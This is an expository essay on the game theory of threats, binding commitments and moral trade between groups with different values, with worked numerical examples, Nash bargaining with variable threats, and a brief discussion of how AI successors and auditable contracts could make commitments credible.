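# Threats and binding commitments between groups with different values, and how carrying them out can make the future worse than nothing

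## Trade, compromise and threats between groups that want different things

In bargaining theory, a threat is a declaration by one party, the threatener, that it will do something another party, the target, regards as bad unless the target meets a demand. Much of the theory dates from the 1950s, when economists had strikes, tariffs and nuclear deterrence in mind. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended Nash's earlier treatment of bargaining to situations in which threats can play a role, and the economist Thomas Schelling asked how anyone comes to believe a threat that would also hurt the person making it. More recently, philosophers who study the long-run future have taken up the subject. They hope that groups with very different moral views could share the future by trading with one another, and they worry that threats could spoil it.

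### Moral trade

Ordinary trade works because people have different tastes and needs. In *Moral Trade*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2015) pointed out that differences in moral views can also make trade possible, and he called such trade "moral trade". In his first example, Victoria is a vegetarian who wants to reduce animal suffering. Her friend Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty and eats meat, mostly because it is a bit more convenient. They agree that Victoria will give 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty for as long as Paul eats no meat. Both think this makes the world better, because Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering for a modest sum, while Paul gives up something he hardly minds losing and several hundred dollars a year go to the poor.

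People with directly opposed goals can also trade. In Ord's second case, Rebecca and her coworker Christopher are on opposite sides of a bill, and each is about to give $1,000, hers to a gun rights charity and his to a gun control charity. The two gifts would roughly cancel out. Both also like Oxfam, so they agree to give it the full $2,000 instead.

Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill apply the idea to the settlement of space in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). They doubt that most people will converge on the correct moral view, and think the most likely route to a future close to the best possible one is trade among groups that still disagree. MacAskill gives an example in *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a short summary of that essay. Environmentalists mainly want to preserve natural ecosystems, while total utilitarians, who want the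 sum of wellbeing to be as large as possible, mainly want to spread joy far and wide. The environmentalists could keep the Earth while the utilitarians settle distant galaxies, and each group would get most of what it wants without persuading the other. A future in which groups divide resources and trade, and no single group decides everything, is called a compromise future.

The gain in that example comes from the two groups wanting different places. Groups could also gain from trade if one were more patient than the other, or more willing to take risks. Sometimes the same resources can serve two views at once, as when people who prize bliss and people who prize wisdom build a society that is both blissful and wise. But suppose both groups value resources linearly, so that the hundredth galaxy is worth as much to them as the first, and each has one very particular use for galaxies. Then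 no arrangement may serve either group much better than keeping its own share. In the Forethought essay, this obstacle to compromise is separate from threats, but the two are related because a group with linear values can always use more resources, and if it has little to sell, it may look for another way to get them.

Trade also needs trust. Ord distinguishes factual trust (that Paul really isn't eating meat) from counterfactual trust (that he wouldn't have given it up anyway). MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that very capable AI could solve much of the problem of factual trust through iron-clad contracts and very low transaction costs. But iron-clad contracts would also help people make their threats believable.

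### Alice and Bob

In an example from Moorhouse and MacAskill's Forethought essay, Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice is indifferent to it. Alice threatens to mistreat a great many animals unless Bob hands over some of his resources, which she would then spend on things he doesn't value at all.

If Bob pays, he loses resources that he could have put to good use. If he refuses and Alice carries out her threat, the animals suffer. Bob will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice, though he may not if he refuses and she drops the threat. Paul, by contrast, does not think that Victoria makes the world worse.

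Alice differs from Rebecca, the gun rights donor, in her motive. As in Alice's case, Rebecca's $1,000 would have set back something another person cares about, and that person, Christopher, gave something up to stop it. But Rebecca was going to donate anyway, because she wanted the bill to fail. Alice has no use for mistreated animals and brings them up only because Bob minds. Schelling made much the same point about military force in *The Diplomacy of Violence*. Inflicting suffering gains nothing directly. It can only change somebody's behaviour, and for that the victim has to see it coming and be able to avoid it by giving way.

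Ord's analysis of trade helps state the difference. He plots each available option by how good it is on each party's moral view, and marks what happens without a trade as the default. People who trade freely will only agree to options that neither of them ranks below the default, which is called the disagreement outcome in bargaining theory. Alice replaces Bob's disagreement outcome with a much worse one, then offers him the old one back in exchange for what she wants.

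Once she has done that, paying her does look like a trade, because both of them would rather see Bob pay than see Alice carry out the threat. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on what makes threats feasible, notes that the payoffs at this point have the same structure as ordinary bargaining over gains from trade. The difference only shows up against the original default. *Extortion and trade negotiations* spells out the comparison as a list of conditions:

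- The threatener does best if the target gives in.
- The target does worse by giving in than under the default.
- Carrying out the threat leaves the threatener worse off than under the default, and worse off than backing down.
- Carrying out the threat also leaves the target worse off than under the default.

The target of a threat would much prefer that the threatener could not make believable threats, whereas a customer haggling over a carpet does not wish the dealer were unable to sell carpets.

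All of this assumes that the parties agree about the default, and often they don't. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans took the default to be a Cuba without nuclear missiles, while the Soviets took it to be that a country could station missiles on its allies' territory, as the United States was doing in Turkey. Ord raises a smaller puzzle of the same kind. A man who gives animals no moral weight could start eating meat just so that vegetarians will pay him to stop. This is close to what Alice does if the default is what he ate last year, but it is a sale if the default is what he eats today. Ord isn't very worried, because people would stop making offers if they came to believe that their offers were making things worse. That seems a fair reply when the payer starts the exchange. It is less reassuring in Alice's case, because she starts the exchange and may have committed herself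 before Bob hears of it.

### What a threat consists of

The philosopher White, writing on coercion, describes a typical threat in nearly the same terms as above. The speaker tells someone that unless they do or refrain from doing something, the speaker will harm them or bring about some other consequence they do not want. Including other unwanted consequences matters when groups have different values. Alice never touches Bob or his property, but her act counts as a threat because Bob regards the result as bad, and it would still count even if nobody else did.

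The concession is what the target gives up to avoid the harm. If the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, the result is an executed threat. A threat is credible when the target has good reason to expect the threatener to carry it out. Alice's threat is hard to make credible because mistreating animals takes effort and gains her nothing once Bob has refused. Schelling wrote in *An Essay on Bargaining* that the distinctive feature of such threats is that the threatener has no incentive to carry them out, either before the event or after it. But if the threat looks likely to work, the threatener does have an incentive to commit in advance to carrying it out.

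A binding commitment fixes what a party will do later, so that it cannot, or will not, back out. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled realizing as a graduate student that the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself. MacAskill mentions a second route, self-modification, in which a group changes its preferences or how it makes decisions until it is really willing to carry out the harm.

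Little public writing applies these ideas to groups that might one day divide up the future. Moorhouse and MacAskill note this in the Forethought essay (August 2025) and say it is partly because learning about threats can sometimes make them more likely, so people are reluctant to share their research widely. They add that they have not looked into the issue much themselves. The worry is reasonable, but Schelling's basic mechanism has been in print for about seventy years, so any danger in publishing presumably lies in the details. Because of this reticence, claims about threats in the far future mostly rest on short arguments and toy cases, and the more careful reasoning comes from people who were thinking about wage disputes and wars.

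### Causing harm and withholding a good

Alice could have made a milder threat, such as to destroy something Bob values, stop doing something he likes, or refuse him a good she could easily produce. In the Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill find these threats less worrying. They think that for the same sacrifice, Alice can generally get more leverage by threatening to cause a specific harm than by threatening to destroy or withhold a compensating amount of good.

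One reason is that withholding and destroying can do only limited harm. *Factors of extortion scenarios* describes a different Alice and Bob, who own $10,000 each. This Alice has a button that costs her $500 to press and destroys all of Bob's money, and she demands $1,000 for not pressing it. This Bob can lose at most $10,000. The Bob who cares about animals can lose more than the value of everything he owns, because the harm is not to his property, and Alice can keep adding to it as long as she has resources to spend.

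The other reason is that doing harm may take fewer resources than doing good. In the original preface to *Arms and Influence*, reproduced in Isegoria's *The power to hurt is a kind of bargaining power* (2026), Schelling lamented that it is easier to destroy than to create. A fire can undo years of building work in an hour, and $20 billion of nuclear weapons can destroy more than $20 billion of foreign investment can create. Both examples involve destroying something good, whereas Alice threatens to create something bad, so they support the claim about leverage only by analogy. The Forethought essay leaves open the empirical question of whether a technologically advanced group could produce what its neighbour hates with fewer resources than what its neighbour loves.

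A threat to withhold also tends to leave the target no worse off than if the other party had never existed. Every negotiator who might walk away is making this kind of threat, and it is easy to believe because doing nothing usually requires no sacrifice. But withholding can also be severe. *Extortion and trade negotiations* describes two people, one with water and one with food, who will both die if they fail to trade, so a refusal to trade is about as bad as an attack. Moorhouse and MacAskill also point out that the law today typically offers far less recourse against someone who threatens to withhold a large good than against someone who threatens a harm. So threats to harm tend to give more leverage than threats to withhold, but not always.

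### An example in numbers

In a simple example, groups A and B each hold 50 units of resources, value resources linearly, and have nothing to gain by trading. Each group scores the future by its own values, and a score of zero means it is as good as an empty future. Before anyone makes a threat, the disagreement outcome is that both groups use their own resources and each scores the future at 50.

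Now suppose that A can spend 5 units to produce something that A is indifferent to and B counts as a loss of 60. If A does so, A has 50 − 5 = 45, and B has 50 − 60 = −10. By B's values, the future is now worse than an empty one, even though B still controls all 50 of its units. A used a twentieth of the world's resources to do this. The harm ratio is the harm to the target, by the target's own values, per unit that the threatener spends. Here it is 60 / 5 = 12.

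Suppose further that A demands a concession of 20 units. There are then four ways for things to go.

| What happens | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|
| A makes no threat | 50 | 50 |
| A threatens, B concedes 20 units | 70 | 30 |
| A threatens, B refuses, A backs down | 50 | 50 |
| A threatens, B refuses, A executes the threat | 45 | −10 |

The numbers are invented, and the size of the harm matters a good deal. If B counted the harm as a loss of 40, an executed threat would leave B with 10, which is bad but still better than nothing. But the pattern is what separates a threat from a trade. A likes the second row best, B likes it less than the first, and in the last row both groups are worse off than when they started.

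B's decision depends on whether it expects a refusal to lead to the third row or the fourth. If B expects the fourth, it is better off conceding 20 units. But after a refusal, A is choosing between a score of 50 and a score of 45. If A cares only about its score and is still free to choose, it will take the 50, and if B knows this, B has no reason to concede anything.

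## How a commitment or a change of preferences makes a threat believable

Group A's trouble in the numerical example is that, after a refusal, it would rather back down than do what it threatened. The example forms a short game tree, in which each further indent is a later choice:

- A makes no threat. Both score 50.
- A threatens, and B has to choose.
  - B concedes 20 units. A scores 70 and B scores 30.
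  - B refuses, and A has to choose.
    - A backs down. Both score 50.
    - A executes the threat. A scores 45 and B scores −10.

Game theorists solve a tree like this by backward induction, working out the last choice first and then the earlier ones. Since A would back down at the last choice, B refuses, and A gains nothing by threatening.

The threat succeeds under another pair of plans, in which A would execute it after any refusal and B concedes. This pair is a Nash equilibrium because neither group could do better by changing only its own plan. B would fall from 30 to −10 by refusing, and A would gain nothing by changing its plan because B never refuses. Backward induction rules the pair out, however, because A would abandon its plan if B did refuse. A lacks a way to show B that it would carry out the threat.

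### Giving up the freedom to back down

Schelling's answer was to remove A's option to back down. B would then choose between 30 and −10 and would concede, so A would gain 20 units by losing that option. Schelling compared this with the doctrine of the "last clear chance" in accident law. Before a crash, there is often a point after which only one driver can still prevent it. If one driver speeds up until he cannot stop, and the other realises this, the other has to yield.

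A can make its threat believable by making backing down worse for itself than carrying out the threat, even if backing down remains possible. Schelling imagined a man who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The man makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, and he shows the seller the bet. Similarly, A could promise an outsider 6 units if it backs down. After a refusal, A would then be left with 44 if it backed down and 45 if it carried out the threat.

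But the seller may be able to undo such a bet by going to the third party, and B may be able to do the same. The third party gets nothing if A executes the threat, so he would gain by accepting 1 unit from B to release A from its promise. Schelling suggested making bets with so many people that bringing them all into the negotiation would be impractical. He also imagined firms that specialise in holding such contracts and whose business depends on a reputation for never renegotiating them.

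A threatener can also arrange for someone else to carry out the threat. Finkelstein (1999), in *Threats and Preemptive Practices*, gives the example of Abigail, who threatens to tell Burt's wife that he is having an affair if he applies for a job Abigail wants. Burt has little reason to believe she would do it, because the affair is with Abigail and she has her own reasons to keep it secret. But she could pay someone to tell his wife if he applies. Schelling's version is an agent whose salary depends on carrying out the threat and who suffers none of the other consequences.

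### Reputation and repeated threats

A might also carry out a threat to make its later threats more believable. Schelling observed that an insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a private citizen can, because it has future claims to think about. Suppose A expects to demand another 20 units from a third group. A loses 5 units by carrying out the threat against B, so it comes out ahead if doing so raises its chance of success with the third group by more than 25 percentage points. This works only if the third group finds out both what A threatened and what A did.

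Reputation also makes a threat believable only if A might make more threats later. If everyone knows which threat will be the last, A will have no reputation to protect at that point, so the target will refuse and A will back down. A then gains nothing by carrying out the threat before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier threat. People rarely know which negotiation is their last, so reputation does matter in practice. But it would matter little to groups that divided up the whole future in a single settlement.

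*Threats without Binding Commitment* (Shavell and Spier, 1996) models a threatener who cannot commit to carrying out a threat if the target refuses to pay, or to holding back if the target pays. If carrying out the threat would leave the threatener worse off, the target pays nothing.

If the threatener would gain by carrying out the threat, the outcome depends on how long the two sides will deal with each other. Suppose the threatened act would bring A a one-off gain of 5 units. If the relationship has a known last period, A will act in that period whether or not B has paid, so B won't pay then. A expects this and has no reason to wait, so B pays nothing in earlier periods either, and A acts. If there is no last period, A may hold back as long as it expects further payments worth more than 5 units, and B may keep paying. So in this model, without commitment, Alice has no power because she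 has no use for mistreated animals, but Rebecca, the gun rights donor, could have some because she wants to make her donation anyway.

In the published version, Shavell and Spier (2002) note the important assumption that the threatener cannot repeat the threat after carrying it out. Schwarz and Sonin (2004), in *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments*, instead let the threatener act in small steps, either by taking a visible action that has only a small chance of starting a war or by doing harm in portions as small as it likes. The threatener may then extract a steady stream of payments, even if a war would hurt both sides. Schwarz and Sonin compare this with a manager and a worker. If the manager can only fire the worker, he needs to work just hard enough that she is indifferent between firing and keeping him. If she can also impose small penalties, she can get more work out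 of him.

A's threat seems easy to divide in this way. A could spend half of its 5 units, then half of what remains, and so on, without ever reaching a last portion. Having no last portion matters because, in Schwarz and Sonin's model, a blackmailer who can do harm only a fixed number of times again gets nothing. So B isn't safe just because A has signed no contract. But in the model the payments can be an equilibrium without having to be one, and B pays only if it expects A to keep taking the steps.

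### Changing what the threatener wants

If A binds itself with a bet or a contract and B refuses, A will wish it could get out of it. Self-modification removes that wish by changing A's preferences. Suppose A changes them so that, once B has refused, it values carrying out the threat at an extra 6 units. It then ranks carrying out the threat at 45 + 6 = 51 and backing down at 50, so it will carry out the threat willingly. If B concedes, the new preference has no effect and A gets 70. If B refuses, A gets 45 by its old values but does not regret carrying out the threat.

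With a preference this weak, A would be easy to buy off. After refusing, B could offer 2 units, and A would take 52 over 51. To hold out for the full 20, A needs an extra of at least 25. The promise to the outsider must also be larger than 6 units if B can make counter-offers. But a change of preferences has an advantage over the promise, because it leaves no outsider for B to pay off. It also leaves no contract for a court to strike down, which is one reason such changes would be hard to outlaw.

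Anger and pride can make ordinary people's threats believable in a similar way. Schelling noted that a threatener might pretend to want revenge so badly that he would carry out the threat even if it hurt him too, and that this works best for people who really are vengeful. Such people usually didn't choose to be that way, but a group that could edit its own preferences might choose them for their effect on its neighbours.

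A could also keep its preferences and change how it makes decisions, for instance by adopting a rule that it always does what it has said it will do. It would then carry out the threat despite disliking it, whereas the new preference would make it enjoy doing so. The result for B is the same, but the rule also makes A keep its promises.

Once B has refused, an A that really wants to carry out the threat has no reason to restore its old preferences, because doing so would stop it from getting what it now wants. But if only A's leaders have changed their preferences, the other members may overrule them to avoid the harm that carrying out the threat would do to A, and B may refuse because it expects this.

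### What the target has to see

B will concede only if it knows about the change before it chooses and expects the change to last through a refusal. If B can't tell whether A has changed, its choice can't depend on the change. A then gets 70 with or without the change if B concedes, but if B refuses, A gets 45 with the change and 50 without it. So changing never helps A and sometimes hurts it. B knows this, so it has no reason to expect that A has changed.

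The change may be worthwhile for A even if B doesn't always notice it. Suppose B notices with probability q, concedes when it notices, and refuses when it doesn't. By A's old values, its expected payoff is then 70q + 45(1 − q), which is more than 50 when q is above 0.2. A one-in-four chance of being noticed would therefore be enough in this example. When B doesn't notice, it refuses, A carries out its threat, and both groups lose.

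*Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) models individuals who meet at random to play a two-person game. Each acts on its own preferences, which may differ from the game's actual payoffs, but its success in reproducing depends on those payoffs. When players can't see each other's preferences, any stable outcome is a Nash equilibrium of the game with its actual payoffs, so unusual preferences bring no lasting advantage beyond what that game already allowed. When players can see each other's preferences, any stable outcome must be efficient. Since an executed threat is inefficient, this result doesn't show that visible preferences favour extortion. The model also concerns populations that evolve over many meetings, rather than a group that changes its preferences before a single major negotiation.

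The literature on strategic delegation gives a more complicated answer, because others may see that a group has hired an agent without seeing the agent's contract. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, found that hidden contracts don't change a game's Nash equilibrium outcomes under fairly standard conditions, but that under others they can serve as commitments. The first result doesn't rule out that a hidden contract could help make A's threat believable, because the outcome in which B concedes is already a Nash equilibrium.

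Koçkesen and Ok's *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (2002) uses a bargaining example to show how a commitment could help make a threat believable. The first player makes either a low offer, which gives him $5 and the second player $1, or a high offer, which gives him $1 and her $5. If she rejects the offer, both get nothing. She would like to threaten to reject a low offer, but he wouldn't believe her, because $1 is better for her than nothing. So he makes the low offer and she accepts.

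Suppose the second player hires an agent to reply for her. Under a "tough" contract, the agent is paid only for rejecting a low offer or accepting a high one. If the first player can read this contract, he makes the high offer. If he can see only that she has hired an agent, he has to guess whether the contract is tough or "weak", meaning that it pays the agent for accepting any offer. A low offer earns the first player $5 if the contract is weak and nothing if it is tough. A high offer earns him $1 either way, so it is the better choice if he thinks the chance of a tough contract is more than four in five.

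Two kinds of equilibrium are possible here, one in which she hires nobody and gets the low offer, and one in which she hires an agent who is probably tough. Koçkesen and Ok think the second is more reasonable. Hiring costs money, and she would not pay an agent to do what she could do herself, so if she hires one, the first player should infer that the contract is tough. They assume she cannot renegotiate the contract once the game has begun. *Unobserved Delegation*, by the economists Fershtman and Kalai, also describes cases in which unseen delegation helps, depending on repetition, the chance of being observed, and whether the agent is given incentives or instructions.

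B may not need to read A's new instructions if it can see that A gave up a lot to hand its affairs to somebody new, because B can then guess why A did it. The inference is weaker if A had an ordinary reason for the change, as a group replacing its leaders usually does.

### Can it be rational to carry out a failed threat?

A needs these devices only if a rational A would back down without them. Some philosophers have denied that it would. If they are right, A could simply decide to carry out its threat, and anyone who knew A was rational would believe it.

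The dispute grew out of nuclear deterrence. Retaliating after an attack might do no good, yet intending to retaliate might prevent the attack. In 1978 the philosopher Gregory Kavka described several paradoxes of this kind. One of them, as Finkelstein explains, concerns the principle that it is wrong to intend what it would be wrong to do. Under a parallel principle about rationality, it would be irrational to intend retaliation that one could see would be pointless.

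Kavka later put the problem more simply in a puzzle, which *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) retells. A rich scholar who is very good at reading intentions will pay you a million dollars at midnight if he believes that you intend to drink a toxin the next morning. The toxin would make you miserably ill for a day. The payment doesn't depend on whether you actually drink it. You have a strong reason to form the intention, but in the morning you will have no reason to drink. If you know this now, it is hard to see how you can sincerely intend to.

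Dworkin (1985), in *Nuclear Intentions*, sorts some of the positions on deterrence. Kavka and David Lewis treated whether to make a threat and whether to carry it out as logically independent questions. Gauthier and Dworkin held that if the threat is justified, carrying it out needs no separate justification. By "justified", Gauthier meant rational.

Gauthier's early defence of deterrence, as Finkelstein sets it out, compares the expected results of threatening and not threatening, assuming that A carries out the threat if it fails. If B refuses with probability p, A can expect 45p + 70(1 − p) from threatening and 50 from doing nothing, so threatening is better when p is below 0.8. On Gauthier's early view, A may then rationally make the threat, and should carry it out if B refuses, because that was part of the best plan. Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, denied that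 the rationality of the intention carries over to the act, and insisted on judging each on its own merits. Kroon (1996), in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, sets out a harsher argument that anyone disposed to retaliate must be failing to see that retaliation would be irrational, and so must be irrational.

By 1994 Gauthier had changed his mind about threats, though not about promises. He still thought a rational person would drink the toxin, because someone who takes the money and drinks is better off than someone who never formed the intention. Carrying out a failed threat is different. Suppose you and I share the upkeep of a farm lane, and you propose to stop contributing. I threaten to let the lane decay unless you do your part, although I would rather maintain it alone. If you stop anyway and I carry out my threat, I am worse off than if I had said nothing. In the numerical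 example, A would get 45 by carrying out its threat, when it could have had 50 by never threatening. Gauthier concluded that carrying out such a threat is normally irrational, and that a rational person who knows this can't sincerely make it. He admitted this was somewhat embarrassing, since he had defended deterrence more than once.

Gauthier accepted that a threat could be rational as part of a policy. A firm that punishes every competitor for cutting prices might lose money on one punishment but gain from the policy as a whole. In the example, A gains 20 units from each successful threat and loses 5 each time it carries one out, so a policy of threats benefits A if it succeeds more than once for every four failures. This defence doesn't extend to what he called apocalyptic threats, which would bring disaster on the threatener if they failed. No earlier gains could make up for that, so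 a rational person can't sincerely make one. He also suspected that fully rational people might not make threats at all, because the rational response might be a policy of resisting them.

The appeal to policies soon met an objection too. If the very first threat fails, A has had no benefits from its policy and can point only to benefits it may never get. According to Finkelstein, Gauthier came to accept this objection. She thinks he drew the line in the wrong place, because threats are awkward for being gambles, and promises can be gambles too. One of Gauthier's own examples supports her. A farmer promises to return a neighbour's help when there is an 80 per cent chance that the exchange will be worth 8 to him and a 20 per cent chance that it will be worth nothing. He expects 6.4 from this, against 5 without the neighbour's help. If the exchange turns out to be worth nothing, he is worse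 off for having promised, just as A is worse off for having threatened when its threat fails.

Derek Parfit argued that a disposition can be useful to have without making it rational to act on it. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (Parfit 2001), two people live on a desert island and can read each other's dispositions. One becomes a threat-fulfiller, who hopes to enslave the other by threatening to set off a bomb. The other reasonably becomes a threat-ignorer to keep his freedom. Then, in a momentary lapse, the threat-fulfiller demands a coconut and threatens to blow them both up. Gauthier once accepted that it would be rational for the threat-ignorer to refuse, even knowing that both of them would die.

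Gauthier later held that it is rational to act on a disposition only if there is still reason to think that acquiring it made one's life go better. Parfit then changed his story so that being a threat-ignorer had once saved the man's life, and rescuers have just landed on the beach. The disposition has still done the man more good than harm, so on Gauthier's revised view he should refuse to hand over the coconut, even though he could soon be free if he handed it over. Gauthier could say instead that it is rational to act on a disposition only if it is useful when one acts. But then he would lose his argument for keeping promises, since being trustworthy is often useful only while one is making the agreement.

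In another of Parfit's cases, a robber threatens a man's children to make him open his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber, who sees him take it, realises that threats won't work. While the drug lasts, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Taking the drug was rational. On Gauthier's view, burning the manuscripts was also rational because it came from an advantageous disposition, but Parfit found that hard to believe.

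Parfit's view seems to me the stronger one here, at least for threats, but it gives targets little reassurance. He allows that it can be rational to make oneself disposed to do something irrational, and in the example A gains by becoming a threat-fulfiller if it expects B to notice and concede. On his view, though, A can't make a rational B believe the threat just by deciding to carry it out. A would need an indirect method, and Parfit's examples, drugs and hypnosis, have drawbacks of their own. A group that could easily rewrite its preferences and show its neighbours the result could make its threats believable even if Parfit is right.

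### Successors and contracts that cannot be broken

Advanced technology might make it easier to commit credibly. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group working to prevent conflict between AI systems, suggests that such systems could make credible commitments by creating subagents bound to instructions that others can audit. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* says that computer systems could become much better at making their inner workings clear to others and at committing to actions that depend on what others do.

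A successor that B can audit would remove several of the difficulties that Schelling's negotiators faced. Suppose A hands its resources to a successor with instructions to carry out the threat after any refusal. B can then read the instructions instead of judging A's character. If the successor has no use for bribes, B can't bribe it to relent, and if A has kept no power over it, A's regret after a refusal makes no difference. An unbreakable contract, perhaps written as a program that moves resources automatically, could do the same without a successor.

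B would still have to check that the instructions it has read are the ones that will run, and that A has no hidden way to stop them. It would also have to predict how the successor would respond to a refusal. Such a prediction should be easy for a short contract, and much harder for a successor that learns and reasons for itself. How far such checks could go is an open question. It matters because in the example, a one-in-four chance of B noticing the change was enough to make it worthwhile for A.

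The same tools would also help groups that want to cooperate. Finkelstein describes two farmers, Clarence and Doreen, who each need help with ploughing and will both retire after the harvest. Clarence's field is ready this week and Doreen's next week. If Doreen helped him first, Clarence would have no selfish reason to help her afterwards. She expects this, so she doesn't help him and both lose. If he could visibly bind himself to return the favour, both fields would get ploughed. Koçkesen (2007), in *Unobservable contracts as precommitments*, finds that when both sides can sign contracts with third parties, delegation can help them cooperate as well as give one side an advantage.

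In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, two AI systems face a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both prefer neither betraying to both betraying. Each could commit to cooperating if and only if the other has made the same commitment. Binding commitments could also lock two groups into incompatible demands. But a group that gave them up altogether would lose some of the trades that make a compromise future attractive, including many in which one side has to deliver first.

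## How much a threat can extract

A believable threat determines what happens if talks fail, but it leaves open how much B will give up. Suppose B believes A's threat and expects a score of −10 if it refuses. A demanded 20 units in the example, but it could have asked for more, because B would rather give up all 50 of its units and score 0 than refuse. B would also rather give up 5 units than 20, and A would rather accept 5 than carry out the threat.

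If A could bind itself to a single demand before B could respond, it could ask for nearly everything. Nash's 1953 model covers a more even case, in which both sides can commit to threats but must then bargain over the terms.

### Nash's two stages

Kohlberg and Neyman (2017), in *Cooperative Strategic Games*, describe the model as a competitive stage followed by a cooperative one. In the first stage, each side declares what it will do if talks fail, and the two declarations determine the disagreement outcome. In the second, the sides choose the joint plan with the largest total payoff and share the gain over the disagreement outcome.

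The rule for sharing comes from a paper in which Nash set four requirements, as Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994) explain in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*. The agreement should waste nothing and treat the sides alike if their positions are alike. It should not depend on the scale on which each side measures its payoffs, or change when irrelevant alternatives are removed. Only one rule meets all four, and it picks the agreement that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. If value can pass from one side to the other unit for unit, the product is largest when both gain the same amount.

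In the example, failed talks leave A with 45 and B with −10, a total of 35. An agreement avoids the harm and leaves 100 to share, so it gains them 65 together, or 32.5 each. A ends up with 45 + 32.5 = 77.5 and B with −10 + 32.5 = 22.5. A shorter way to get A's share is to take half of the total plus half of the difference between the disagreement payoffs:

A's share = ½ × 100 + ½ × (45 − (−10)) = 50 + 27.5 = 77.5

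B has lost 27.5 of its 50 units even though nobody has done any harm. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) gives another example in which bargaining from threats leaves a player worse off than a Nash equilibrium of the same game.

B's loss comes entirely from A's freedom to choose the disagreement outcome. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, quote John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's distinction between fixed and variable threats. Threats are fixed if the situation determines what each side gets without an agreement, and variable if each side can commit to a way of retaliating. With fixed threats, A and B would each keep 50.

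The figure of 27.5 is better read as a benchmark, roughly what an arbitrator would award if he took both sides' threats at face value, than as a forecast. Kalai and Kalai show that the main solutions for variable threats, which several game theorists built on different principles, all give the same answer when value is transferable and both sides have full information. But they also note that games with contracts and voluntary commitments have many equilibria, so choosing one requires a further principle. Osborne and Pitchik, in *Profit-sharing in a collusive industry*, used Nash's solution to predict how a cartel would divide its profits. They valued it for giving a single answer, but conceded that it lacked a well-formulated account of how self-interested players would reach that answer.

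### The value of a higher harm ratio

Suppose A pledges to spend x units on harm if talks fail, and each unit does k units of harm to B. Failed talks then leave A with 50 − x and B with 50 − kx. The difference is (k − 1)x, and A gets half of it on top of its original 50:

A's share = 50 + (k − 1)x / 2

Each unit that A pledges therefore shifts (k − 1)/2 units from B to A. In the example k is 12, so A gains 5.5 units for each unit pledged, or 27.5 for all 5. If k is 1, A gains nothing, because carrying out the threat would hurt A as much as B. If k is below 1, making the threat weakens A's position.

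A spends none of the pledged units if B concedes, so it has a reason to pledge more. At a harm ratio of 12, pledging about 9 of its 50 units would be enough to extract everything B owns. Pledging more than that would gain A nothing further, because B has no more to give, and would increase A's loss if talks fail. At a harm ratio of 3, A would have to pledge all 50 units to take everything.

A also gains from finding something that B hates more. Raising the harm ratio from 12 to 16 with the same 5 units would increase the concession from 27.5 to 37.5, so it would be worth A's while to use up to 10 units finding out how. *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)*, an essay on how different theories of bargaining fit together, objects that it would be a terrible idea to automatically adopt a solution that rewards players for inventing ever nastier threats. In a comment on the essay, Vanessa Kosoy replied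 that she wasn't convinced there was a real problem. She attributed the bad impression to empathy and morality, and empathy is already part of what players want. If a threatener feels some empathy for the target, carrying out the threat is worse for the threatener, but this doesn't help B, because A is indifferent to the harm.

### When both sides can threaten

Suppose B can also spend 5 units to do 60 units of harm by A's values. If both carry out their threats, each scores 50 − 5 − 60 = −15. Because these scores are equal, A and B would get 50 units each. The table shows how they would divide the 100 units after each pair of pledges.

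| | B pledges nothing | B pledges 5 units |
|---|---|---|
| A pledges nothing | A 50, B 50 | A 22.5, B 77.5 |
| A pledges 5 units | A 77.5, B 22.5 | A 50, B 50 |

Each group does better by pledging, whatever the other does. If both pledge and then reach an agreement, they end up with what they would have had without any threats. But if talks fail, both are left at −15 instead of 50. Neither can safely withdraw its threat, because the other would then take 27.5 units.

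Unequal threats only partly cancel out. If B's 5 units did 30 units of harm to A, failed talks would leave A with 15 and B with −15, so A would get 65 in a deal. B would still get 12.5 units more than it would with no threat of its own.

### Three conditions for extortion

In *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, Tobias Baumann approaches the question from the threatener's side and asks when extortion is worth trying. He expects it to work well only if three conditions hold together:

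- The threatener would gain more from a concession than it would lose by carrying out the threat.
- Conceding would cost the target less than the further loss it would suffer by refusing.
- Carrying out the threat would hurt the target more than the threatener.

With a concession of 27.5 units, the example meets all three. A would gain 27.5 and risks 5, a ratio of 5.5. B would lose 27.5 by conceding and 32.5 more than that by refusing, a ratio of about 0.85, just below 1. The harm ratio is 12. A demand of 20 units would lower A's ratio to 4 but also lower B's to 0.5, so B would have a stronger reason to concede.

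Baumann offers the conditions as rules of thumb and doesn't derive them, but the first is easy to justify. If A stands to gain more than it risks, the threat is worth making even if it fails half the time. With the concession in Nash's model, A's gain is (k − 1)/2 times what it risks, so the first condition holds when k is above 3. The other two hold whenever k is above 1. So by Baumann's test, a threat made to win that concession is attractive if carrying it out would harm the target more than three times as much as it would harm A.

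A counterthreat can make a demand fail the test. If B can answer with an equal threat, A risks 65 units for a gain of 20, and the harm ratio falls to 1. But a weaker counterthreat may rule out only small demands. In the earlier example, Alice can pay $500 to destroy Bob's $10,000 and demands $1,000. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives Bob a button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own. If he is certain to press it in reply, her potential loss rises to $2,500 and her ratio of gain to loss falls from 2 to 0.4, so demanding $1,000 no longer looks worthwhile. Nash's formula gives her $4,750 without Bob's button and $4,250 with it. If she demands $4,250, her ratio is 1.7, so she may still have a reason to threaten him.

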